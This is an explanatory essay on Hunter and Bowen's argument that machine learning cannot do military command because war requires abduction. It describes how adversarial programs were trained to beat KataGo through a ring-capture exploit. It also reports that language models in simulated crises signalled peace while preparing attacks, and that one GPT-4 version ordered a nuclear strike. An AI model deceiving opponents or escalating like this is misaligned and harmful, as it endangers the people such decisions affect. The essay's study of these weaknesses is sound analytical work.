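# Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen's argument that AI cannot make military command decisions

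## The article, its authors and the view of military AI they oppose

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort images, to predict when machines will break down and, increasingly, to draft plans. People who study war disagree about whether AI could also take over a commander's work of deciding what forces should do and why. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that it cannot. They say that war demands abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, performs induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case. They think neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make machine learning capable of abduction. They call people who expect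 AI to assist with or make command decisions "AI optimists" and describe the optimists' predictions as "dangerously wrong".

Both authors worked at the University of Leicester when the article came out, Hunter as a research associate in nuclear politics and Bowen as an associate professor of international relations. Bowen moved to Durham University in 2024, and Hunter has also left, for the University of Copenhagen. Bowen writes on space warfare and strategic theory, and the University of Leicester's *Dr Bleddyn Bowen* lists Clausewitz first among the theorists he studies. Neither author is a computer scientist, so for the technical half of their case they rely on Erik Larson, whom they describe as a former insider of the field. In their acknowledgements they credit his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* with "the initial spark".

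The *Journal of Strategic Studies* received the manuscript on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, put the article online on 7 August 2023 and printed it in January 2024. Hunter and Bowen updated it after submitting it, since their notes cite a 2023 Palantir product for defence and a 2023 paper on generative models that learn from their own output. But many of the systems they discuss are older, such as the chess and Go programs and IBM's Watson. They would presumably say that their claim should hold for later systems too, because it concerns the kind of reasoning involved.

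### Command, machine learning and the three kinds of inference

A command decision is a choice by someone with military authority about what forces are to do and for what purpose. Military writers usually sort these decisions into three levels. Tactics concerns how particular fights are conducted, operations combine fights into a campaign, and strategy uses campaigns for political ends. Higher levels generally involve longer time horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes strategic decisions as long-term and large in scale, with effects that are heavy but not imminent. Hunter and Bowen apply their thesis to tactics as well as strategy. The notes to their later interview on Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* include the line "Targeting things is a command decision", which would extend the argument even to the choice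 of what a drone strikes.

Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to data or feedback instead of writing out its rules. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is one example. Developers train it on text, and it can then answer questions, plan and use software tools. Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks, and Hunter and Bowen use the term for existing machine learning. They contrast it with general AI, which in their words "only exists in science fiction".

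A bakery example illustrates the three kinds of inference. Suppose a customer knows that the bakery closes on every public holiday and that Monday is one. Concluding that it will be closed on Monday is deduction, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose instead that the customer has walked past on forty ordinary Mondays and found it open each time. Expecting it to be open next Monday is induction, which is reasonable here but can fail. Now the customer arrives on an ordinary Monday and finds the shop dark. The holiday rule doesn't apply, and the forty Mondays gave reason to expect the shop to be open. The customer guesses that a power cut might explain the darkness and looks to see if the shop next door has lights. That guess is abduction. The power cut was not in the record of past Mondays, and it is only a possible explanation until somebody checks it.

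Marine Corps University's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old and apocryphal story about induction in war. Officials load all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer, ask it when they will win, then go home for the weekend. On Monday they find a card in the output tray: "You won in 1965."

### What the AI optimists claim

The official texts are milder than the label "optimist" suggests. The US Department of Defense released a summary of its 2018 AI strategy in February 2019, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) quoted its aim of using AI "to empower, not replace, those who serve". The uses for commanders were modest, such as image analysis to improve their awareness of a situation (DSIAC, *Pentagon Outlines AI strategy*). The foreword to Britain's 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy goes further, describing a soldier in the field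 with portable devices that recommend courses of action. When the Pentagon replaced its 2018 strategy in 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and "improve the quality and accuracy" of them.

None of this amounts to an AI general. Hunter and Bowen define optimists as both people who expect AI to *assist* with command decisions and people who expect it to *make* them, which are very different expectations. A proof that machines cannot do abduction would refute the expectation that AI will make command decisions, but it would not rule out AI assisting wherever a commander can use a good induction.

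The bolder claims come from individual writers. Hunter and Bowen draw mainly on Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot* (2021). They also use Keith Dear's 2019 article on AI and decision-making in the *RUSI Journal* and a 2016 article by Kareem Ayoub and Payne in the journal that later published Hunter and Bowen's article. Payne teaches at King's College London and came to the subject through the psychology of strategy. The recurring arguments in this literature are that AI decides faster than people, is free of human bias and fatigue, and has already beaten people at strategy games such as chess and Go.

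Optimists about military AI can accept that the technology is not ready. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on British defence, describes the AI needed for many military tasks as immature and lists working in new settings with very little training data as an open research question. Hunter and Bowen think that question is already settled against AI, so much of the disagreement is about whether a failure that both sides recognise is temporary.

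### Speed, and the loop behind it

The argument from speed rests on a model of combat that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed from the 1970s onwards. In the model, a pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by working out what its movements mean, decides on a manoeuvre and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle of observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop") begins again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already passed. Over the next two decades, as the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) recounts, Boyd kept refining these ideas, and others applied the loop far beyond air combat.

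If the side with the quicker OODA loop wins, and computers are quicker than staffs, then the side that gives more of the loop to computers should win. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* describes the loop as a popular way to frame this argument, and points out that it came from a setting with few inputs and tight constraints. In *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, Delaporte (2026) updates the argument for language models and argues that officers can use them to question large operational databases in ordinary language and quickly get courses of action.

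Hunter and Bowen doubt the value of speed and put its "benefit" in quotation marks. By their central thesis, extra computing power only produces inductions sooner, which is no use if the situation calls for a new explanation. For a full analysis of Boyd's loop they refer readers to Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, and the history there supports their argument. The familiar circle of four equal steps is a simplification. In Boyd's later diagram, most of the complexity lies in observation and orientation, and orientation includes cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and the work of pulling ideas apart and recombining them. A force that misreads its enemy and hurries through the rest of the loop only makes its mistake earlier. Orientation is also the natural place for abduction, since somebody has to make sense there of a report that does not fit.

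Suchman also quotes work that fits Hunter and Bowen's argument less well. In it, the former US Air Force chief scientist Endsley and colleagues describe decision-makers who act quickly by sorting a situation into a class they already know and applying the response that goes with it. This is pattern matching, which looks much like induction. If experienced officers work this way much of the time, machine learning could do a fair share of what they do, and abduction would matter mainly in the cases that fit no known class. Hunter and Bowen can plausibly reply that those cases decide wars, but that depends on how often war surprises people and how much those surprises matter, which logic alone won't settle.

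Speed also brings a risk of escalation. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne described a RAND war game about a crisis in East Asia. The players were all human, but they were told to assume that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembered it, each side expected the other's machines to escalate, felt pressure to move first, and escalated quickly. He said he didn't know whether a real crisis would go the same way, and a single tabletop exercise can't show that it would.

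The argument from speed now has critics inside the US Army's own schools. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, warns that the rush to act first is reducing the loop to "predict-act", without the feedback that lets a force correct itself. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) rejects the idea that replacing military judgement with faster computation will bring an advantage in decisions.

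According to Hoffman's *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (2023), Payne hopes that AI can help with strategy by giving senior leaders more time to deliberate with their computer support systems. The leaders could still do the abductive reasoning themselves, at their own pace. Hunter and Bowen's thesis gives no reason to think this arrangement is impossible.

### Bias and fatigue

The argument from human weakness starts from the undisputed fact that soldiers and commanders work under stress, with poor information and too little sleep. *Enhancement of modern defense capabilities by convergence of cognitive neuroscience* cites cognitive overload and fatigue among the reasons to look to AI for support. Computers don't get tired, so the optimists are right about fatigue.

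Hunter and Bowen's premise also explains how AI can be biased, since a system that reasons from past cases will carry forward any flaws in how those cases were selected. Payne largely agrees. He told the Carnegie Council that people who give a machine their wishes also pass on biases and errors they have never examined, and he gave the example of a face-recognition system that failed on black faces because its training data contained too few of them.

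Later work on language models has mostly strengthened this reply. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of such models in military decisions, treats regional bias as measurable. It also warns that framing effects, where the wording of a problem changes the answer, make keeping a human in charge a weaker safeguard, because people tend to defer to output they don't understand.

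Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found large swings of a related kind. He had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, nine open-ended and twelve with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game it played against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. A deadline changes which choices are sensible, so a change of behaviour is not in itself a bias. But a staff that had tested either model under only one condition would have badly misjudged it under the other. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were so few games.

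### Is Payne an optimist?

Hunter and Bowen cite Payne more than any other optimist, and they criticize him on several points, including that he calls some aspects of war "less bounded" in one place and treats war as unbounded in another. But on the ability of machines to command, he is closer to them than the word "optimist" suggests. In *I, Warbot* he credits AI with exploratory and combinatorial creativity, but not with the transformative creativity that a novel problem requires. "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists," he writes, in a line that Hoffman quotes. In the Carnegie Council interview he expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on questions such as what the enemy is thinking and how hard they will fight.

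Similarly, Hunter and Bowen list James Johnson among the writers who refer favourably to Boyd's loop, but in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* he argues that AI cannot safely complement human understanding of the strategic environment, "let alone replace" it.

Hunter and Bowen disagree with Payne mainly about the lower levels of command. He told the interviewer it was "entirely plausible" that an autonomous system might one day do the operational commander's job of joining up separate fights and bringing forward reserves. He also counted himself, half in jest, among "the revolutionaries". Hunter and Bowen argue that machines can do neither this job nor tactical command. They make the same complaint about two other sceptics, Adam Aycock and William Glenney, whose view they call "not pessimistic enough" because it seems to grant AI some tactical sense, even though the two reject games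 as a model of war.

Payne has since become more optimistic about AI's ability at strategy. He reports that in the 2026 crisis games the models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, which is close to what he had expected machines to find hard. The design helped them, since each turn began with an instruction to assess the opponent's intentions and forecast the next move. They also played only against one another, so the results are weak evidence of how they would do against a human commander. In more than 300 turns, no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

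## What war demands of a commander, and why games and simulations leave it out

Hunter and Bowen take their account of war mainly from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose unfinished book *On War* came out in 1832, after his death. Clausewitz asks the reader to imagine a traveller who decides, late in the day, to cover two more stages of a journey before dark. With fresh horses and a good road, this should take four or five hours. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, and the traveller is glad of any bed at all. Clausewitz called such difficulties friction. An army suffers more friction than a traveller does because each of its thousands of people can get lost, fall ill or misread an order. Chance events, such as changes in the weather, add to it.

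An army also has an enemy who will try to wreck any plan he learns of, whereas the hills on the traveller's road stay where they are. In April 2026, Shaheer Ahmad restated Hunter and Bowen's case in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication. Ahmad describes this contest with an enemy using Clausewitz's word *Zweikampf*, a duel between two political wills.

Those wills can change during the fighting. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations forces fought to drive the invaders back. By October they were fighting to unite the country, and after China entered the war they returned to something like the original aim. Even a staff that had planned perfectly for the June aim could not have calculated from it whether to cross the 38th parallel in October. Angry Planet's list of topics for its interview with Hunter and Bowen includes a similar point, "Killing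 more doesn't mean winning more".

Engineers can represent some of this. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* treats the fog of war as "partial observability", meaning a system has to choose while some facts are missing, late or deliberately false. Such models can also include chance and an opponent. But someone has to specify what counts as success, and in Korea that changed. So shifting purposes seem harder for machines to handle than friction or chance.

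Hunter and Bowen's title calls the optimists' picture of war "kitsch", a word for art that gives easy pleasure by leaving out whatever is difficult. Their target seems to be a picture of war as a string of battles in which everything works and both sides can see the board. In a note, they blame this partly on the optimists' choice of examples, since many manual wargames "avoid battle-centrism" and have designers who try hard to simulate friction, so they are not against wargames as such. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) make a related complaint in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, describing current practice as increasingly a fight with "a one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy".

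### Chess, Go and a dogfight

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won mostly by search. It listed its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those replies and so on, examining about 200 million positions a second. A formula scored the position at the end of each line on factors such as material and the safety of the king. The machine then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, to find the first move that led to the best score it could force. Its makers wrote most of the formula by hand, so Deep Blue hardly used machine learning, which is presumably why Hunter and Bowen note it as an exception. The method needs rules that never change, a board that both players see in full, and a definition of checkmate. It also needs a complete list of the opponent's legal moves, which no general has.

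Go has too many possible moves for this to work. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong players' moves from records of expert games. It then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, its tree search focused on promising moves and used these estimates instead of playing every line to the end. Self-play worked because the rules of Go determine the winner of each practice game immediately and indisputably. Nobody can fight millions of wars for practice, and historians can still disagree about who won a war decades after it ended.

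In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, in 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. Hunter and Bowen cite this defeat, but Pelrine's strategy came from another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures the ring before KataGo reacts. Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned to do this without a computer's help. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly. *Human games*, the researchers' record of matches against people, lists two games in which a Go novice beat it, by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

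The episode partly supports Hunter and Bowen, because KataGo's training had left it unable to handle positions that beginners can learn to handle. But it also counts against them, since a machine-learning program found a weakness in its opponent that human players had apparently missed, and finding such weaknesses is a large part of a commander's job.

More training taught KataGo to defend well against the original attacker, but new attackers could still beat it. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its practice games from ring positions when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The researchers trained new attackers, one of which beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. *Beyond the Board*, a summary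 by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts that attacker's win rate at 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536. Another attacker won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, using an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training that attacker took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues retrained the defender against a new attacker in each of nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But another new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of its games against it at 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design did not remove the weakness either.

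More data did help against each known attack, but it didn't produce a general grasp of rings, which human players pick up easily. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of superhuman programs. The attackers needed free access to the program they were learning to beat, which an enemy in war would not usually have. However, an enemy could get that access by stealing the program, or by buying the same commercial model.

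The optimists' example closest to real combat is the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A program from a small company, Heron Systems, had been trained to fly in a simulator, and it won all five simulated gun duels against an experienced F-16 pilot. The simulator gave the program the exact position of the other aircraft at every moment, which a real pilot would have to see, infer or guess. Each side's goal, to shoot the other down, was also set in advance. In a real crisis, a pilot may first have to work out whether the other aircraft is hostile, and then whether shooting at it would serve any purpose. Hunter and Bowen also endorse a doubt raised by the political scientists Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who noted that a simpler threat fooled the system after it had adapted too closely to complex ones.

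### An argument from a card game

Hunter and Bowen's more abstract objection to treating war as something a machine could solve is undecidability, which they call "the biggest hurdle we identify". A class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every question in it correctly. They complain that Payne's *I, Warbot* does not engage with this problem.

Alan Turing found the standard example in 1936. Suppose a program, the checker, could always predict correctly whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes in the text of some program, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When the contrary program is run on its own text, it runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker is wrong either way,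 so no such checker can exist.

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, carried this result over to Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game in which players summon creatures to fight. They did it by building a computer out of cards. Turing's model of a computer has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. The card version works like this:

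1. Creatures make up the tape. A creature's type stands for the symbol in a cell, with 18 types for 18 symbols, and its strength stands for the cell's distance from the head. Green creatures lie to the left of the head and white ones to the right.
2. Thirty-six cards make up the table of rules, one for each combination of the 18 symbols with the machine's two internal states. Some cards let players edit the text of others, so a card can come to read "Whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a 2/2 white Sliver". This means that on reading symbol 1 the machine writes symbol 18 and moves left.
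3. To read a cell, a player called Alice casts a spell that weakens every creature by two. Only the creature at the head is weak enough to die. Its death triggers the matching rule card, which creates a replacement. Further spells then adjust the strength of the other creatures, which has the effect of shifting the tape.
4. If the computation stops, the last rule creates a blue creature and Alice wins. If it never stops, the game is a draw.

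A procedure that could always predict the result of such a game could also predict whether any program will stop, and Turing showed that no procedure can do that. The cards force every move, and the proof doesn't rely on luck or hidden cards. Churchill told Ars Technica that a game of Magic can compute "literally any function" that a computer can. A follow-up paper, *Magic* (2020), proved that optimal play is even harder, at least as hard as deciding every statement of arithmetic.

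Hunter and Bowen seem to reason that if calculation cannot solve the card game Magic, it cannot solve war, which is far less orderly. Their notes cite Paul the octopus and other animals famous for predicting football results soon after the Magic proof, so they may well regard a machine's forecast of a war as a lucky guess.

The proof supports much less than this. People can't solve every case of an undecidable problem either, so a human commander watching Alice's game would face the same limit as a computer. The game also can't show who makes better decisions, because its players have none to make. And the difficulty comes from asking about an unlimited future, whereas most of a commander's questions have a deadline. No procedure can tell in every case whether Alice will ever win, but anyone can find out whether she will win within ten turns by playing ten turns.

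A program also doesn't need to solve a game to play it well. Computer scientists have solved checkers, but nobody has solved chess or Go, and programs play both better than the best people, apart from odd blind spots. In Go, researchers can prove the exact answer to some local puzzles about whether a group of stones will survive, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* analyses 83 of these. KataGo plays whole games superbly without proving such answers. Churchill and colleagues themselves cite work from 2009 onwards on programs that play Magic.

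The argument from undecidability is also in some tension with the rest of Hunter and Bowen's case, because a theorem about a game with fixed rules does not apply directly to war if war has no fixed rules. They could reply that they only want to refute anyone who expects enough computing power to work out a war's result in advance. The argument does succeed against that expectation, but a machine that only guessed well would still be useful. They could also reply that a person, unlike a machine, can recognise a hopeless question and ask a different one. That may be true, but it is a claim about how machines reason, which undecidability does not establish.

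### Rebuilding a battle as data

If games are too tidy, developers might train a system on real war instead. An early attempt to record a battle in detail began soon after 26 February 1991, when US armoured cavalry defeated part of the Republican Guard in a sandstorm at 73 Easting, a line on a map of the Iraqi desert. DARPA set out to rebuild the battle as a simulation. Researchers interviewed soldiers who had fought in it, studied the ground, and used this evidence and other records to reconstruct the vehicles' movements in a networked simulator. Viewers could then watch the battle from any position, and analysts could change the conditions and run it again.

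The case helps show why Hunter and Bowen expect so little from more data. A reconstruction can preserve where the tanks went and what they hit, but American witnesses could say much less about what the Iraqi commanders believed or why they stayed where they were. The reconstruction also covers only one battle, which one side won easily. Rerunning the battle under new conditions produces more battles, but these are synthetic data made by a simulator.

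Hunter and Bowen cite a 2023 study of synthetic data by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that generative models trained on their own output get worse, in quality or in variety, unless each round includes enough fresh real data. AlphaGo's games against itself were also synthetic, but they made it stronger because the rules of Go determine who won. The designers of a war simulator, by contrast, have to decide for themselves how far a sandstorm cuts visibility or when a brigade gives up. A system trained on a million runs learns those assumptions thoroughly, whether or not they are right. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* raises a different concern about real records, asking whether a country puts itself at a disadvantage by relying on AI wargames built mainly on historical data, given that statistical learning is "essentially conservative".

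### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike chess programs, language models can play games in which players make moves in ordinary language and bluff. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models acted for fictional countries, and several tended to escalate. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to match human preferences ordered a full nuclear attack, explaining, "I just want to have peace in the world." Payne also describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, behaved differently depending on how the scenario was framed, and responded little to differences between opponents.

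Payne's own crisis games came closer to war as Clausewitz described it. Both sides chose at the same moment from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, so neither could wait for the other's move. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being one to three steps more violent than the player intended, and only that player learned it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

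The models coped with some of this. Claude reasoned that one of its own accidents might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next move missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. The worst misses came when a deadline changed what an opponent was willing to do. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, so Gemini 3 Flash predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons on the nineteenth. Instead, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. (Payne's main text gives this account, but some of his footnotes record all-out war as the model's own choice.) Gemini's error looks very much like the failure of induction that Hunter and Bowen would expect, although Payne points out that people make the same mistake. The models also mostly kept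 attacking past what Clausewitz called the culminating point, after which an attacker who continues loses the advantage.

The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead won the game outright. This gave players a reason to escalate that real leaders do not have in the same form. The definition of winning also stayed the same throughout, so a change like the one in Korea in October 1950 could not happen.

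In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay thinks that the King's College results offer only limited insight into real escalation. He designed his simulations differently and got quite different results, using hundreds of runs to simulate a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one in 2035. Keay gave the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, and their use usually stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining, whereas all 21 of Payne's games produced a winner. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises gave similar results on when nuclear use becomes likely, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the model had already received lessons from wargames. He says he aims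 to explore possible paths and does not claim to predict which one a war would take.

Simulated crises help show how a particular model behaves under particular rules, and can expose a weakness before anyone relies on it. They are much weaker evidence that the model could command. Payne himself asks whether the models' written reasoning drove their choices, since GPT-5.2 described its worsening position in the open-ended games and carried on as before. A command decision also includes deciding what the fighting is for, which Payne had largely settled before play began. Human players in a wargame face many of the same limits, and armies don't usually choose their generals on wargame results alone. A harder test would put a model into one of the manual wargames that Hunter and Bowen speak well of, against people who know they are facing a machine, with an umpire who changes the political aim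 halfway through.

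## Why the authors say machine learning cannot reason as a commander must

Hunter and Bowen could drop everything they say about chess, Go and card games and still keep their main argument, which is about logic. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Command decisions need abduction.
2. Machine learning performs only induction.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can do the work of the other.
4. So more data and computing power will not make machine learning able to command.

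The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is plausible, at least if it means that commanders sometimes need abduction. The other two have become much harder to defend since 2023.

### Guessing what lies over the hill

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), reproduces his three steps: somebody observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas.

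War constantly produces surprising facts because the enemy hides what he is doing. The Duke of Wellington told the politician John Wilson Croker that the business of war is to find out what you don't know from what you do. Wellington called this guessing what was on the other side of the hill. The notes to *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cite Croker's papers directly after an encyclopedia entry on abduction, so Hunter and Bowen presumably consider Wellington's guessing a form of abduction.

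Clausewitz's idea of coup d'œil, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, gives Hunter and Bowen less support than it seems to, because quickness is not evidence of abduction. Breaking Defense (2021) describes the traditional picture of a general like Napoleon, who surveys the whole field from a hill and decides at once. But an officer who has seen many flank attacks may simply recognise another one, which is the pattern matching that Endsley and colleagues describe. Gerras and Hill (2025) argue that military AI is about to surpass the intuition of even the most experienced commanders. Their claim is easier to believe if intuition is mostly recognition.

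Much of command also relies on other kinds of reasoning. An intelligence officer can deduce from the enemy's doctrine where its reserve ought to be, and can infer from its last five attacks that the next will come at dawn. Military thinkers have long disagreed about how much guesswork remains. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* contrasts Clausewitz, who saw tactics as a form of art, with the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, who took a more probabilistic approach. It places the US military nearer to Jomini and the German military nearer to Clausewitz. A follower of Jomini could accept that commanders sometimes need abduction and still give most decisions to a machine.

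### Hume, black swans and the shortage of wars

Hunter and Bowen draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume to explain the weakness of induction. Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Deduction can't justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because "it has worked so far" is itself an argument from the past to the future.

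However, Hume's problem applies to people as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to prefer a human commander. A general who expects a bridge to bear tanks today because it did yesterday is relying on induction. Abduction doesn't escape the problem either, since its conclusions can also be false.

The "black swan" supports their case more strongly. Europeans had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in 1697. A longer record of white swans would only have made Europeans more confident that all swans were white. Writers on risk now use "black swan" for a momentous event that past experience gave no reason to expect.

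Wars are also rare and differ from one another. A developer can train an image classifier on millions of labelled photographs, but there have been only about a hundred wars between states since 1815, and a model can learn little about drone warfare from those of the 1860s. Sensors can now record almost every vehicle movement in a current war, but all of that data comes from one war, and the enemy may change his habits once he notices that his opponent has learned them.

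### Larson's claim, and a stronger one

Hunter and Bowen take the gap between induction and abduction from Larson. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the kinds of inference are distinct, that machine learning is induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. One example they take from the book is Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. Its engineers had to write rules to guide its inductions, so part of its apparent insight came from people.

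Nobody knows how to automate abduction, but that doesn't prove it can't be done, and the Pentagon has treated it as an engineering problem. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes a programme to build an engine that would generate rival interpretations of events from sources that might be deceptive. Polaris Alpha, a startup working with DARPA, agreed that no such system yet worked at scale but expected this to change soon.

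The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop goes further, arguing that computation alone can never produce understanding, so machines will always be prone to some absurd mistakes. An article in Military Strategy Magazine presents his argument to strategists. Bishop relies largely on John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Philosophers remain deeply divided over it, and the article's author takes no side. Even if Bishop is right, an army would still need to know how often a machine makes such mistakes and how often human commanders make bad ones, and neither can be worked out from his argument.

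### An enemy withdraws

Suppose a brigade commander learns that the enemy has left a ridge it had held. In past records, to use invented numbers, 80 per cent of such withdrawals were routs, 15 per cent were redeployments to another sector and 5 per cent were lures. A system relying only on these frequencies would classify the withdrawal as a rout and recommend pursuit. That classification would be right four times in five, provided the same proportions still held.

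A commander using abduction asks what would make the empty ridge unsurprising, and what else should then be true. Routed troops leave vehicles and wounded behind. Troops leaving for another sector take their equipment with them, and so do troops who want the brigade to follow them into a valley covered by hidden guns. A patrol reports that the ridge is clean. Bayes's rule then combines the old frequencies with the chance of a clean ridge under each explanation:

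| Explanation | Share of past withdrawals | Chance of a clean ridge | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rout | 80% | 5% | 4% | 25% |
| Redeployment | 15% | 60% | 9% | 56% |
| Lure | 5% | 60% | 3% | 19% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 16 per cent. Pursuit now looks much less attractive. A computer can do this arithmetic as well as a person can.

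Philosophers disagree about whether this is all there is to choosing the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two sides. Peter Lipton and Finnur Dellsén, among others, treat inference to the best explanation as a qualitative version of Bayesian reasoning. Igor Douven thinks it differs because it gives a good explanation a bonus beyond what Bayes's rule allows. Hunter and Bowen cite Douven's encyclopedia entry, but his view doesn't help them much here, because a program can add a bonus too. Part of the evidence for his view comes from computer simulations of agents that reason this way.

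Getting the right explanation into the table is harder. Perhaps the enemy has left because he is about to blow up a dam and flood the valley. No calculation on the three existing rows will add that explanation as a fourth. Peirce's schema doesn't show where the hypothesis comes from either, because its second line already contains it. Lipton distinguished generating hypotheses from selecting among them, and according to Salimi and colleagues, most scholars read Peirce's abduction as the generating half. Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on that reading, because machines can plainly do much of the selecting.

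An enemy who knows that pursuers look for wreckage can leave burnt-out trucks on the ridge. A system that has learned to associate wreckage with routs will become more confident of the wrong answer. The enemy also controls the first column of the table, because if lures work he will use them more often than the record suggests. In a real trial recounted in Military Strategy Magazine, US marines got past a DARPA system for detecting human movement by doing somersaults and by hiding under cardboard boxes, though a moving box would probably have made a human sentry suspicious.

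But deception also works on abduction. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to suggest that the Normandy landings were a feint before the main attack near Calais. That story explained the facts well, and German commanders held divisions back for weeks. Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which would explain a great deal if true, from likely ones. A good deceiver supplies a lovely explanation that is false. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models may be especially prone to favoring lovely explanations, because their training rewards text that people find compelling.

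### Does training fix the kind of reasoning?

Developers build machine learning systems by induction, but the finished system may be able to reason in other ways. Natural selection does not reason, but it produced people who form hypotheses. A language model would be better at predicting the last chapter of a detective story if it could work out who committed the murder, so training on text could in principle favour something that works like abduction. Developers now also reward models for solving problems correctly, not only for matching existing text.

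Floridi and colleagues doubt that language models reason abductively. They argue that the models produce text from learned associations, and that this text looks abductive because the training data is full of people's explanations. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning suggests a weak battery because so many people have written that this might be the cause. They expect such systems to do poorly when a case is truly new. They also describe a tendency they call "over-abduction", where a model offers an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information, which would be a serious fault in the case of the empty ridge.

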